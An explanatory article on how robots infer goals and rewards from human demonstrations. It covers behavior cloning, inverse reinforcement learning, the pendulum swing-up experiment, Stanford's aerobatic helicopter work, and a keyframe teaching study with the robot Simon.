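# Reward inference and goal specification in robot learning from demonstration

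## What a robot can take from a demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task. Sensors record a person, or sometimes another robot, performing the task, and a learning program turns the recording into something the robot can use on its own. Researchers also call the method imitation learning or programming by demonstration. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, trace it to the early 1980s, when manufacturers hoped it would spare them the tedious manual programming of factory robots.

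Later work gives more reasons to teach robots by demonstration. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) recommends the method for behavior that somebody can show but that a programmer can neither script nor easily write down as a quantity to maximize. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that a robot may exploit a badly chosen score in undesirable ways, and that learning by trial and error can use a lot of resources or be unsafe.

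A recording contains more than the task. When somebody sets a cup on a coaster, the recording includes the cup's final position, the route of the hand, the bend of the elbow, the speed, and the pressure of the cup on the coaster. Some of these details are part of the task, and others are habit or accident. Separating the two is a central challenge of the field, according to the textbook.

### Recording the task

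In kinesthetic teaching, the demonstrator moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot's sensors record joint angles and torques. The motors often cancel the arm's weight so it moves easily, as Calinon explains in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*. Beginners need little training. But a person can steer only a few joints at once, which mostly rules out fast movements, and the recordings often need smoothing. Legged robots and many-fingered hands are hard to teach this way.

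Teleoperation means driving the robot remotely, with a joystick, a virtual-reality headset or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. The equipment takes effort to build and the operator may need longer to learn it, but teleoperation works on humanoids, robotic hands and underwater robots. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that feedback delay, camera viewpoint and the burden on the operator all shape the recorded movements.

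A camera can instead film people doing the task with their own hands. This is easiest for the demonstrator and yields far more material: Ego4D, a collection of first-person video from nine countries, contains 3,670 hours, while DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, contains 350. But human video lacks joint angles, gripper signals and touch measurements, and it cannot show how a robot would have performed. As a compromise, the demonstrator can use a handheld, robot-style gripper with a camera on it. The device records the gripper's movement with no robot present. People used one such device, the Universal Manipulation Interface, to record 1,400 demonstrations of arranging cups in 30 locations.

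*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of data as a tension between scale and closeness to the robot. Every hour of real-robot data requires hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene, but the recorded actions will run directly on the robot that produced them.

### A human body and a robot body

A robot cannot directly copy the movements in a video of a person, because the two bodies differ in limb length, strength, and the number and range of their joints. A two-jawed gripper, for example, has no obvious equivalent to a five-fingered hand. The correspondence problem is deciding which robot movement counts as "the same" as a given human movement. To use a video, a program must at least recover the scale of the scene, align the camera's view with the robot's, map the hand onto the gripper, and check that the robot can reach the resulting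 positions.

Ravichandar and colleagues write that kinesthetic teaching eliminates the correspondence problem because the data are already in the robot's own joint angles. Calinon claims only that it simplifies the problem, which seems safer. Billard and colleagues also count a change of object as a correspondence problem, and a wider cup requires a wider grip even if the demonstration used the robot's own arm. The best way for an expert to act also may not be the best way for a robot with different capabilities, which is one reason to infer the goal of a movement.

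### A decision problem with the reward missing

Roboticists usually describe the choice of actions as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Gammelli and colleagues, it has five parts:

- the states *x*, which describe the robot and its surroundings, such as the joint angles and the position of the cup;
- the actions *u*, such as motor commands;
- a transition model *p*(*x*′ | *x*, *u*), the probability of each next state *x*′ after taking action *u* in state *x*;
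- a reward function *R*(*x*, *u*), which gives a number for how well the robot is doing at that moment;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy, π(*u* | *x*), is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. The best policy has the largest expected total of discounted rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

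In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function *R*, and the robot looks for a good policy by trial and error. In learning from demonstration, the robot has trajectories instead of *R*. Each trajectory is a sequence of states and actions (*x*₀, *u*₀, *x*₁, *u*₁, …) from someone who was presumably trying to achieve something.

*A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) defines the reward for a task as *R* = *G* − *C*, where *G* scores the goal and *C* is a background cost that depends on the robot and stays the same across related tasks. In the cup example, *G* would score whether the cup is on the coaster, and *C* might penalize time and energy use. A human demonstration reflects both the goal and the costs of moving a human body, such as one with a stiff shoulder, and the robot has no reason to copy those costs.

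### Copying the motion or the policy

A robot can take the motion, a policy, or the goal from a demonstration. To take the motion, the robot stores the movement and replays it. If the replay depends only on time, the arm continues the same movement even when somebody bumps the table. Copying a motion can also fail without a bump.

A policy selects an action based on the current state. Behavior cloning learns a policy by supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. An engineer collects the recorded pairs of state *x* and action *u*, chooses a model with adjustable parameters, and has a computer adjust them until the predicted action π(*x*) is close to the demonstrated action *u*, for instance by minimizing the average of ‖π(*x*) − *u*‖². This procedure fits the demonstrated actions without representing the coaster as a goal.

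The method is simple and often effective. Its main weakness is that the robot's errors change which states it encounters next. A slightly wrong action puts the gripper in a state slightly different from the demonstrated ones, where the prediction is likely to be worse, so the gripper drifts towards states that no demonstrator visited. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift. If each step multiplied the deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimeter would grow to about twelve centimeters in fifty steps, enough to miss a coaster.

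Researchers have known about these compounding errors since 1988, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recounts. The errors appear milder when states and actions come from a discrete set than when movement is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for broad classes of imitation algorithms, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help, even if they are infinitely long. These are worst-case results, so behavior cloning can still do well on many real tasks, but they suggest that fitting the same data more cleverly will not solve the problem in general.

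Other remedies change the data or the way the robot acts. In DAgger, the robot acts on its current policy, an expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works well but takes a lot of the expert's time. The action-chunking paper studies policies that commit to several actions at a time, together with demonstrations that include some exploration.

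### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal or nearly optimal. The robot then works out its own way to earn that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to drive across a city as quickly as possible. Behavior cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which gives the robot little guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might find that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that applies to any street.

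Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function to better explain the demonstrations and finding a policy that does well under the adjusted reward. Finding the policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so it can take a lot of computation. Somebody must also choose the mathematical form of the reward. Poor demonstrations can lead to a wrong reward function, and many reward functions fit the same behavior.

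Goal inference is a narrower task. A program is given a finite set of possible goals and picks the one that makes a person's actions so far most likely. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) defines the task this way, under the name goal recognition. Suppose a person holding a cup is equally likely to be heading for the coaster or the sink. If people heading for the coaster pass to the left of a vase nine times in ten, and people heading for the sink do so three times in ten, then seeing the person pass on the left once raises the odds on the coaster from even to three to one.

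Many methods calculate those likelihoods by assuming that people act efficiently. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although setting off east would take no longer. When this person sets off east, the likelier destination is the workplace, but a program that assumes only efficiency rates the two equally. GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal from earlier trajectories and compares new behavior with all of them. In a simulated grid world with habits of this kind, it recognized goals almost perfectly, while a baseline trained without the demonstrations scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that infers goals while the actions are still unfolding, including from plans that go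 wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a scoring rule that the robot can apply to situations the demonstrator never met, while goal inference returns one item from a list of possible goals, or a probability for each. Goal inference can work from part of a movement, whereas inverse reinforcement learning typically needs complete ones. But if the person is taking the cup to the windowsill and the windowsill isn't on the list, more observation will not produce the right answer. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) loosens this restriction by inferring goals as short computer programs, which can express subgoals and their order.

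### Five ways to record the goal of setting down a cup

Even when the aim is clear to everyone, an engineer has to store it in some form. The table shows five possible forms for the cup example, using an arm with seven joints.

| Form of goal | What the robot stores | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key positions | The gripper's place at four moments: above the cup, around it, above the coaster, at the coaster | Where the gripper is at those moments | The route and speed in between, and the pressure on landing |
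| Joint angles | Seven angles at the moment the cup touches down | The arm's whole posture, elbow included | The route to that posture, and the force |
| Contact forces | A downward push of, say, two newtons, then release | How firmly the cup lands | Where it lands |
| Target path | The cup's position at every instant, with a penalty for straying | Route, height and timing | Small departures, where the penalty is low |
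| Reward function | Points for a cup upright on the coaster, minus charges for spills and time | Which outcomes are better than others | Any route, grip or posture that scores equally well |

When the coaster is moved twenty centimeters to the left, key positions still work if the engineer stored the last two relative to the coaster. If they are relative to the table, the robot sets the cup down on bare wood. The stored joint angles also lead to the old spot, and on a robot with a longer forearm they would put the hand in yet another place. Hand positions do not depend on one robot's joints, but Ravichandar and colleagues note that they may require a motion the arm cannot make. The force goal doesn't help the robot find the coaster, since the table pushes back just as hard. An unaltered target path ends in the wrong place and preserves any detour the demonstrator made around a vase that has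 since been removed.

The robot can use the reward function to work out a new movement for the new position. But the reward function doesn't constrain anything it leaves out. Without the penalty for spills, a fast and sloppy delivery would score best.

Engineers can combine these forms. The factory systems of the 1980s stored both gripper positions and forces, then cut the recording into key points. Repeated demonstrations help show which details matter. Billard and colleagues describe programs that look for what stays constant while conditions vary and weight each component of the skill accordingly. The weighted sum then serves as a cost function for the robot's own attempts. The spread of the data can also indicate how much precision a task needs. In Calinon's example, dropping a bouillon cube in a pot takes less care than dropping a sugar cube in a cup. Repeated demonstrations only help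 if the demonstrator varies the right things. If the coaster sits in the same spot every time, the recordings cannot show whether the demonstrator wanted the cup on the coaster or at that place on the table.

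## Following a demonstrated path: a pendulum and a helicopter

A target path stays closer to the demonstration than any other way of recording a goal. Roboticists call the penalty for straying from the path a tracking cost. Because this cost scores movements, a robot can plan and practice with it as with any other reward function, and the robot may end up moving differently from the demonstrator.

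In 1997, a robot arm took its path from a single recording of one person. About ten years later, researchers at Stanford University gave a model helicopter a path that its pilot had attempted several times but never flown exactly.

### A robot arm and a pendulum

In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) used a seven-joint hydraulic arm with a pendulum hanging from its hand. The arm had to swing the pendulum up by moving its hand sideways, then balance it upside down. Cameras recorded a person doing this, and later the robot. In *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on the same task, Atkeson explains that he chose it because people need practice to learn the maneuver, but anyone can see whether it has worked.

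The robot first moved its hand along the path the person's hand had taken. The pendulum rose less than halfway to upright, then swung back and forth around its hanging position. Atkeson attributes the failure to differences in dynamics, which made the same hand path affect the pendulum differently when the robot held it.

The textbook equation for a pendulum on a moving pivot makes this less surprising. For a pendulum of length ℓ,

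θ̈ = (*g* sin θ − *ḧ* cos θ)/ℓ − *c*θ̇

Here θ is the pendulum's angle from upright, *h* is the sideways position of the hand, *g* is gravity and *c* is a drag coefficient. One dot marks a speed and two dots an acceleration. The hand affects the pendulum only through its acceleration. A one-centimeter ripple in the hand's path, repeated three times a second, would hardly show on a plot of position, but it adds accelerations of up to 3.6 meters per second squared, more than a third of gravity. A robot can therefore follow the demonstrated path closely and still push the pendulum quite differently.

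Atkeson and Schaal did not train a policy on the person's hand movements either. They describe learning a complex dynamic maneuver from a single demonstration as difficult, and in a companion paper, *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), they report that planning with a learned model allows rapid learning. A policy fitted to the recording would have had the same problem as the copied path, because it would have predicted hand accelerations suited to the person's grip on the pendulum.

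### The cost and the trials

Instead, the robot learned a model of how the pendulum responds to the hand, and a planner looked for a hand movement that would score well under a tracking cost. In Atkeson's version the cost at each sample *k* is

*C*ₖ = ‖*x*ₖ − *d*ₖ‖² + *u*ₖ²

The four components of the state *x*ₖ are the pendulum's angle and angular speed and the hand's position and speed. The demonstrated state at the same moment is *d*ₖ, so the first term adds up four squared differences. The action *u*ₖ is the hand's acceleration, and the second term discourages violent movements. The planner minimizes the sum of *C*ₖ over the movement. At 60 samples a second, a two-second swing gives about 120 target states.

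This cost differs from copying because it covers the pendulum as well as the hand. With these weights, a hand 20 centimeters off its path adds 0.04 to the cost, and a pendulum half a radian (about 29 degrees) off adds 0.25. The planner can therefore lower the total cost by moving the hand away from the demonstrated path if that keeps the pendulum closer to the demonstrated swing.

In Atkeson's account, the arm succeeded on its third trial. On the first, it simply copied the demonstration. The robot used the data from that trial to build a model of the pendulum, and the planner used the model and the cost to compute a new movement, which got the pendulum a little higher. The robot then added the data from the second trial, and the next plan swung the pendulum all the way up.

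The model assumed no pendulum equation at all. The robot stored its experience in a database and fitted a small local model each time the planner needed a prediction. The data soon showed that the position and speed of the hand hardly mattered for predicting the pendulum's speed, which agrees with the equation. Such a model is rough after one or two trials, and planners tend to make the roughness worse: a search for the cheapest movement will favor whatever movement the model wrongly predicts to be cheap. Atkeson therefore let the plan disagree with the model, at a price. The planner minimized

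Σ [*C*ₖ + λ‖*x*ₖ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)‖²]

where *f* is the model's prediction of the next state and λ sets the price of disagreement. Values of λ from 100 to 100,000 made little difference. With λ at zero the model had no influence on the plan and learning failed. When λ was too high, planning failed because it held the movement too strictly to a poor model.

Atkeson and Schaal also gave the robot a component that learned the task directly from its attempts, without a model. They found that it helped compensate for errors in the model's structure and for slow model learning.

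### How much did the arm infer?

Atkeson and Schaal write that the robot "learns a reward function from the demonstration". This is true in the narrow sense that the demonstration supplied the target states *d*ₖ. The experimenters chose a quadratic cost, the quantities it covered and, in Atkeson's version, equal weights for all of them. Even equal weighting is a choice, because it means one radian of pendulum error counts the same as one meter of hand error. Measuring the hand in centimeters would have multiplied its term in the cost by 10,000.

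The cost also has no term for the pendulum being upright, so the robot gets it upright only because the demonstration ends that way. A weaker arm might do better to swing back and forth once more before the final lift, but this cost would penalize the extra swing heavily for deviating from the demonstration. Once the pendulum was up, a separately learned balancing behavior kept it there for several minutes.

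Using one recording as the target also makes every flaw in it part of the goal. A person who can swing up a pendulum in one clean movement provides a usable target. In aerobatic flight, small errors matter more, and even an expert's recordings contain obvious mistakes.

### A path that no pilot flew

The Stanford helicopters were competition-class radio-controlled models, about 1.4 meters long and five kilograms in weight. The group first tried to write the target paths by hand. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, got reliable flips and rolls this way, though the group later rated them as novice-level. In the tic-toc, a harder maneuver, the helicopter rocks quickly back and forth with its tail toward the ground, like an upside-down clock pendulum. Every handwritten path for it failed because pitch, thrust and movement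 through the air depend on each other in complicated ways.

A pilot could fly the tic-toc, but not perfectly. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) observe that an expert's repeated attempts tend to be imperfect in different ways. Together, the attempts might therefore contain the path the pilot was aiming for, even though no single attempt does.

Averaging the recordings will not recover the path the pilot intended. The pilot flies each attempt at a slightly different speed, so after a few flips the helicopter may be upright in one recording and upside down in another at the same moment. The average of the two is not a point on any flip. Even with perfect timing, an average of several flights may not obey the physics of a helicopter.

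*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the method more fully. The pilot first flew for 20 minutes to provide data for a crude model of the helicopter, and the researchers reused the model for all later maneuvers. He then demonstrated each new maneuver or airshow about ten times, and the researchers kept the reasonably good attempts, typically about five.

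### Estimating the hidden path

The method treats the intended path as a hidden sequence of states and controls, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on, and each flight as a distorted view of it. Two equations carry most of the idea. One covers the physics:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₜ) + *b*ₜ + noise

The hidden path has to be something a helicopter could nearly fly. The function *f* is the crude helicopter model, and *b*ₜ is a slowly changing correction for the model's errors at that point of the maneuver. The corrections were large because the crude model was wrong about vertical acceleration by roughly one to two times gravity during the first 40 seconds of one airshow.

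The other equation relates the path to sample *j* of one of the flights:

*y*ⱼ = *z*₍τⱼ₎ + δⱼ + noise

The number τⱼ marks the point on the hidden path that the pilot had reached at sample *j*. The researchers made the hidden path twice as long as the average flight, so τ advances by two points per sample at the normal pace, one at a slow pace and three at a fast pace. The term δⱼ is a slowly changing drift, included because even an expert has trouble keeping an aerobatic helicopter over one spot. The noise covers sensor errors and the pilot's remaining slips.

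The researchers knew neither the path nor the alignment τ, though either would have been straightforward to estimate from the other. Expectation-maximization is a general method for problems like this. It estimates the hidden quantities using the current settings, uses those estimates to improve the settings, and repeats. The helicopter program runs this cycle as follows.

1. The program starts with a crude guess that stretches every flight evenly along the hidden path.
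2. Keeping the alignment fixed, it estimates the path with a Kalman smoother, a procedure that weighs the physics against the recorded flights at every moment.
3. It updates the noise levels according to how well the path agrees with the physics and with the flights.
4. Keeping the path fixed, it slides and stretches each flight to fit it as well as possible.
5. It re-estimates how often each flight advances by one, two or three points, and goes back to step 2 until the results settle.

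An example using only the helicopter's height shows how the weighing in step 2 works. Suppose the physics predicts a height of 10 meters, with a variance of 4, and a recorded flight gives 12 meters, with a variance of 1. The smoother weights each value by the inverse of its variance, giving (10/4 + 12/1)/(1/4 + 1/1) = 11.6 meters. The result is closer to the recording because the recording is less noisy. The actual smoother does this for all the state variables at once, and uses later moments as well as earlier ones.

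Step 4 uses dynamic time warping, a technique that speech researchers developed to match words spoken at different speeds. Let *Q*(*j*, *t*) be the best score for the first *j* samples of a flight when sample *j* sits at point *t* of the path. Then

*Q*(*j*, *t*) = match(*y*ⱼ, *z*ₜ) + max [*Q*(*j* − 1, *t*′) + log *p*(*t* − *t*′)]

where the maximum runs over the three permitted earlier points, *t*′ = *t* − 1, *t* − 2 and *t* − 3, and *p* is the probability of a step of that size. The program fills in a table of these scores from the start of the flight to the end and then reads off the best alignment, without having to try every possible one.

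Because freezing the path during step 4 is an approximation, a new alignment could in principle make the overall fit worse. Abbeel and colleagues report that the procedure worked very well in practice.

### Which mistakes cancel out

Averaging several flights helps because independent mistakes partly cancel. If the pilot's height at some point of a loop varies by two meters from one flight to the next, the average of five well-aligned flights varies by 2/√5, or about 0.9 meters. But averaging does not remove a mistake the pilot makes every time. If he always sinks a little on the way out of a loop, there is no way to tell from the flights alone whether he meant to.

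The researchers dealt with part of this problem by adding advice, similar to what an instructor would tell a novice pilot. They told the program that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and that the hurricane, a fast backward circle, should lie in a horizontal one. The program treated each piece of advice as another noisy measurement of the hidden path. The advice could not hold exactly, since no helicopter can flip without moving at all, and the researchers set the amount of noise according to how far they trusted it. People therefore stated some of the goal outright and left the program to infer the rest.

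The program was given no advice that loops should be round, but the loops on its inferred path were rounder and more consistent than the ones the pilot had flown. This is good evidence for the idea of a hidden intention, because a pilot would want round loops, and the program inferred them from loops that were all misshapen in different ways.

### From a path to a reward

The researchers then wrote a reward function that penalized the helicopter for leaving the path. The 2008 version also penalized departures from the inferred control settings and abrupt changes in the controls. A computer on the ground replanned the next two seconds of flight twenty times a second. It used a model of the helicopter that the alignment had made more accurate. With all the flights on a common clock, the researchers could fit a separate model to each stretch of the maneuver, using data recorded within a second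 or two of it.

Abbeel and colleagues found that a "fairly wide range of reward functions" worked well with the inferred path. They thought this was probably because the path was very close to one the helicopter could fly. When a target is flyable, the helicopter can keep its errors in position, speed and orientation small at once, so the relative weights the reward gives these errors matter little. If a handwritten target is impossible to fly, the helicopter has to miss it, and the weights determine how the error is divided among the three.

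The earlier project had faced this second situation. Its reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position and orientation, squared controls and squared changes in the controls, and good flight depended critically on the balance among them. The researchers tried to get the weights from a recorded flight with inverse reinforcement learning, but the algorithm works through a series of trial weights, and many of those were unsafe to fly on a real helicopter. So they chose weights by hand, adjusting the ones for features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flips, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation, but the real helicopter oscillated. The pilot's flips had no oscillation, so the researchers raised the penalty on changes in the controls.

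Coates and colleagues note that their method resembles inverse reinforcement learning but extracts a path instead of a reward function. The distinction is a little blurred, because a path plus a penalty for leaving it is also a reward function. In the helicopter work, though, the method inferred only the path. People still chose the penalty, and a rough choice was good enough.

### How well the helicopter flew

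With the inferred path, the helicopter performed the tic-toc on the first attempt, which it had never managed with a handwritten path. In continuous rolls, the standard deviation of its position was about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters in the earlier project, and it used less thrust. The helicopter also flew whole airshows, with loops, stall turns, flips, rolls and inverted hovering in quick succession. On the first run of one airshow, its root-mean-square distance from the target path was 3.29 meters. After the researchers added data from its own flights to the helicopter model, that distance fell to 1.75 meters.

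Abbeel and colleagues conclude that the helicopter flew as well as their expert pilot and often better. Their plots show it keeping to the target path more consistently than the pilot did. This comparison somewhat favors the helicopter, because the computer was given the inferred path as its target and the pilot never saw it. The pilot's own opinion is better evidence, and he agreed that the helicopter flew the maneuvers better than he had in his demonstrations.

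Sometimes the researchers decided that the helicopter should not fly the way the pilot did. In an autorotation, the helicopter descends with its engine disengaged while the air keeps the rotor turning, and just before landing it pitches back in a flare to lose speed. The pilot liked to arrive fast, because he could judge height well and time the flare precisely. The helicopter's sensors measured height less accurately than he did but rotor speed more accurately, so a slower approach was safer for it. The researchers took the pilot's best flare and slowed it down until it ended with no horizontal speed. The helicopter then landed 25 times without damage. The researchers could not have learned from the pilot's recordings that the helicopter needed a different approach, because the reason was its sensors.

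### Chaos from a flip

Pilots consider the maneuver called chaos one of the hardest in the sport. The helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning about its vertical axis at more than 300 degrees a second, so its orientation never seems to repeat. The fast spin made the helicopter's behavior too unpredictable for the standard method.

Abbeel and colleagues got the helicopter to fly the chaos maneuver without any demonstration of it. They had the pilot demonstrate ordinary flips in place, then removed the spin about the vertical axis from the target path, the helicopter model and the cost function. This left only the motion of the rotor disk, the flat circle that the blades sweep out. A controller that tracks only the disk works whichever way the nose points, so the researchers could set the spin separately, at 320 degrees a second.

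The body turns 16 degrees during each command, at twenty commands a second, so a command that points in the right direction at the start is 16 degrees off by the end. The controller compensates by rotating each command by half that angle, 8 degrees, so that its direction is correct on average.

The flips came from demonstrations, but the spin and the decision to leave heading out of the cost did not. A tracking cost that included heading would have penalized the spin as an error, so the maneuver depended on the researchers knowing to discard that part of the demonstration.

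### When the surroundings change

A tracking cost copes well with disturbances. In winds of about 20 miles an hour, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off its path during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees inward to get back, which it did before carrying on. The controller computed that turn, which nobody had demonstrated, from the helicopter's actual position and the penalty for being away from the path.

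But the wind had only moved the helicopter, and the path was still the right one. If a crane blocked the loop, the same cost would reward the helicopter for flying into it and penalize a detour in proportion to the square of its distance from the path.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) cites the pendulum and helicopter work as striking proof of the power of human demonstration, but adds that such methods have limited ability to generalize to new circumstances. The limitation persists in humanoid robots that track recorded human motion. According to *BRACE* (2026), the tracking reward penalizes the changes of pose that uneven ground requires.

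More paths help to some extent. Bagnell points to work in which robots select and blend paths from a library, and for that reason considers the boundary between learning paths and more general imitation unclear. Abbeel and colleagues suggest learning a library of short maneuvers that a planner could string together into a mission. *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (2010) uses several demonstrations to learn a family of variations on a maneuver, and the helicopter flew several of them.

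All of these still need a demonstrated movement that roughly suits the occasion. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already objected to the pendulum experiment's tracking cost for this reason, using the example of highway driving. If a driver pulls out to pass a truck twelve seconds into a recording, the truck will be somewhere else on the next trip. They proposed inferring the weights of a reward built from features such as collisions and lane position.

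## Key positions: teaching a robot with a few poses

A keyframe is one of a few robot configurations that mark the important moments of a task. In the cup example, the teacher records four hand positions, and the robot computes the movement between them. Animators similarly draw the important frames and let software fill in the rest. A keyframe recording omits nearly everything that a tracking cost preserves, including the demonstrator's wobbles, detours and speed. The method depends on the teacher choosing the right moments, and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how well beginners do this.

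### Teaching Simon by voice and hand

Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, compared two forms of kinesthetic teaching using the right arm of Simon, a humanoid upper body with seven joints in each arm. The teacher said "New demonstration" to begin and "End of demonstration" to finish.

With the whole-movement method, Simon recorded its joint angles throughout the demonstration. With the keyframe method, it recorded them only when the teacher said "Record frame", so the teacher could pause, fumble and readjust the arm between poses. After any demonstration, the teacher could ask "Can you perform the skill?" and watch the result.

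### From recordings to a skill

Both kinds of recording went into a Gaussian mixture model, which summarizes many data points as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Each point had eight coordinates, the seven joint angles *q* and the time *t*. The model gives the probability of any combination of them:

*p*(*q*, *t*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *N*(*q*, *t*; μᵢ, *S*ᵢ)

Cluster *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, a center μᵢ and a covariance *S*ᵢ that describes how widely the points spread and which coordinates change together. A simple clustering method gave the first guess for the centers. Expectation-maximization, also used for the helicopter's path, then refined them, treating each point's cluster as the hidden quantity.

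For whole movements, the program first reduced every recording to the same number of samples. To perform the skill, it stepped through time and computed the average joint angles at each instant:

*q*(*t*) = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*t*) [*m*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

Here *m*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the joint angles and the time at the center of cluster *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the rate at which the angles change inside it. The share *h*ᵢ(*t*) is large when *t* is close to *t*ᵢ, and the shares add up to one. Each cluster therefore contributes a short, straight piece of movement, and the shares blend one piece into the next.

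Keyframes needed a different procedure because the pauses between them were not meaningful. The program assigned each pose a time based on its distance from the previous one, assuming a constant average speed. It used as many clusters as the longest demonstration had keyframes, then drew a smooth curve through the cluster centers. After a single demonstration, each cluster held one pose, so the robot moved through the recorded poses. After several, similar poses shared a cluster, and the robot aimed for their average.

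### What 34 beginners taught

The participants were 34 students with no experience in robotics or machine learning. Each used both methods, and the researchers varied which came first. With each method, a participant taught one goal-oriented skill and one gesture. The goal-oriented skills were putting a block through a hole, stacking a block, touching a point with a fingertip and closing a box without moving it. The gestures were a salute, a beckoning motion, a raised hand and a mimed throw. Every target stayed in one place, so the study did not test whether the skills would work with targets in new positions.

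Two of the researchers scored the goal-oriented skills. The last two rows of the table cover a later stage in which 22 of the participants edited keyframes.

| Teaching method | People | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movements | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes, editing their own skill | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Keyframes, editing a supplied skill | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

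Whole movements produced more full successes, but the totals are close when partial successes are included, at 25 people for whole movements and 23 for keyframes. Practice also favored whole movements, because participants could rehearse before recording and did so more when Simon was going to record the whole movement. Seventeen practice sessions before keyframe teaching involved hardly any movement, compared with four before whole-movement teaching.

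Nearly all the whole-movement successes came from people who gave one demonstration. Fifteen of those 20 people succeeded fully, compared with one of the 14 who gave more. This is partly because people who succeeded at once had no reason to continue. But *Augmenting Kinesthetic Teaching with Keyframes* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same study, describes three people whose skill worked after the first demonstration and failed once the program combined that demonstration with later ones.

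The paper attributes this to timing. Suppose the arm must raise its elbow by 60 degrees to clear a box, taking two seconds to go up and two to come down. If one recording starts the lift at two seconds and another at four, their average never rises above 30 degrees, and the arm hits the box. The helicopter researchers had avoided this problem by aligning their flights, but Simon's program only rescaled the recordings to a common length. Timing differences affect keyframes less because the program groups similar poses. Even so, only four of the 23 people who gave several keyframe demonstrations succeeded fully.

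Two animation experts rated the gestures on seven-point scales for emphasis, clarity of intent and closeness to perfection. Both gave keyframed gestures higher ratings on all three. Only the difference in closeness to perfection was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three ratings at once. An advantage for keyframes is still plausible, because it is hard to guide seven joints smoothly by hand, and the keyframe program produces a smooth curve even when the teacher's movements are shaky.

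A keyframe demonstration took longer, at 34 seconds on average compared with 19. Participants liked both methods about equally.

### The forgotten obstacles

People teaching with keyframes often recorded the poses that achieved the goal but left out the ones that would take the arm around an obstacle. Simon then followed its smooth curve and hit the obstacle. Many participants noticed the collision when Simon performed the skill, and they added the missing poses in a second demonstration.

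Teachers who demonstrate a whole movement can hardly leave out the detour around an obstacle. The arm has to go around to reach the target, and the robot records the detour whether or not the teacher is thinking about it. With keyframes, the robot records only the poses the teacher chooses to mark, and these teachers were thinking about the goal. The researchers had not explicitly told them to avoid collisions, so some may have been satisfied with a robot that bumped into something but still reached the target.

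The spacing of the poses also supports this. People used six or seven keyframes on average for either kind of skill, but in goal-oriented skills the poses were about half as far apart, with many clustered around the target. Akgun and colleagues distinguish these goal keyframes from waypoint keyframes, which only help the arm get there. Simon's program treated all keyframes alike, but they suggest that a teacher could easily label the two kinds, and that the robot could then treat the goal keyframes with more precision.

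People could also correct omissions by stepping through the poses by voice and changing, adding or deleting any of them. Of the 22 people who tried this, 10 succeeded fully when they started from their own demonstration, and 14 did when they started from a supplied skill that narrowly failed, such as a touch that missed by a few centimeters. Twelve said the supplied skill made teaching easier, and five said it made it harder. Everyone did the editing last and in the same order, so experience probably accounts for some of the improvement. The supplied skill was also nearly right to begin with, and fixing a visible mistake is probably easier than foreseeing one.

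### Separate models for the movement and the result

If beginners concentrate on the goal, a robot can learn the goal separately from the movement. *Self-Improvement of Learned Action Models with Learned Goal Models* (Akgun and Thomaz, 2015) describes a robot that stores two records at every keyframe. The first is the position and orientation of its hand relative to an object. The second is a set of 71 numbers, taken from an overhead camera that also measures depth, describing the object's position, color, size and surface shape.

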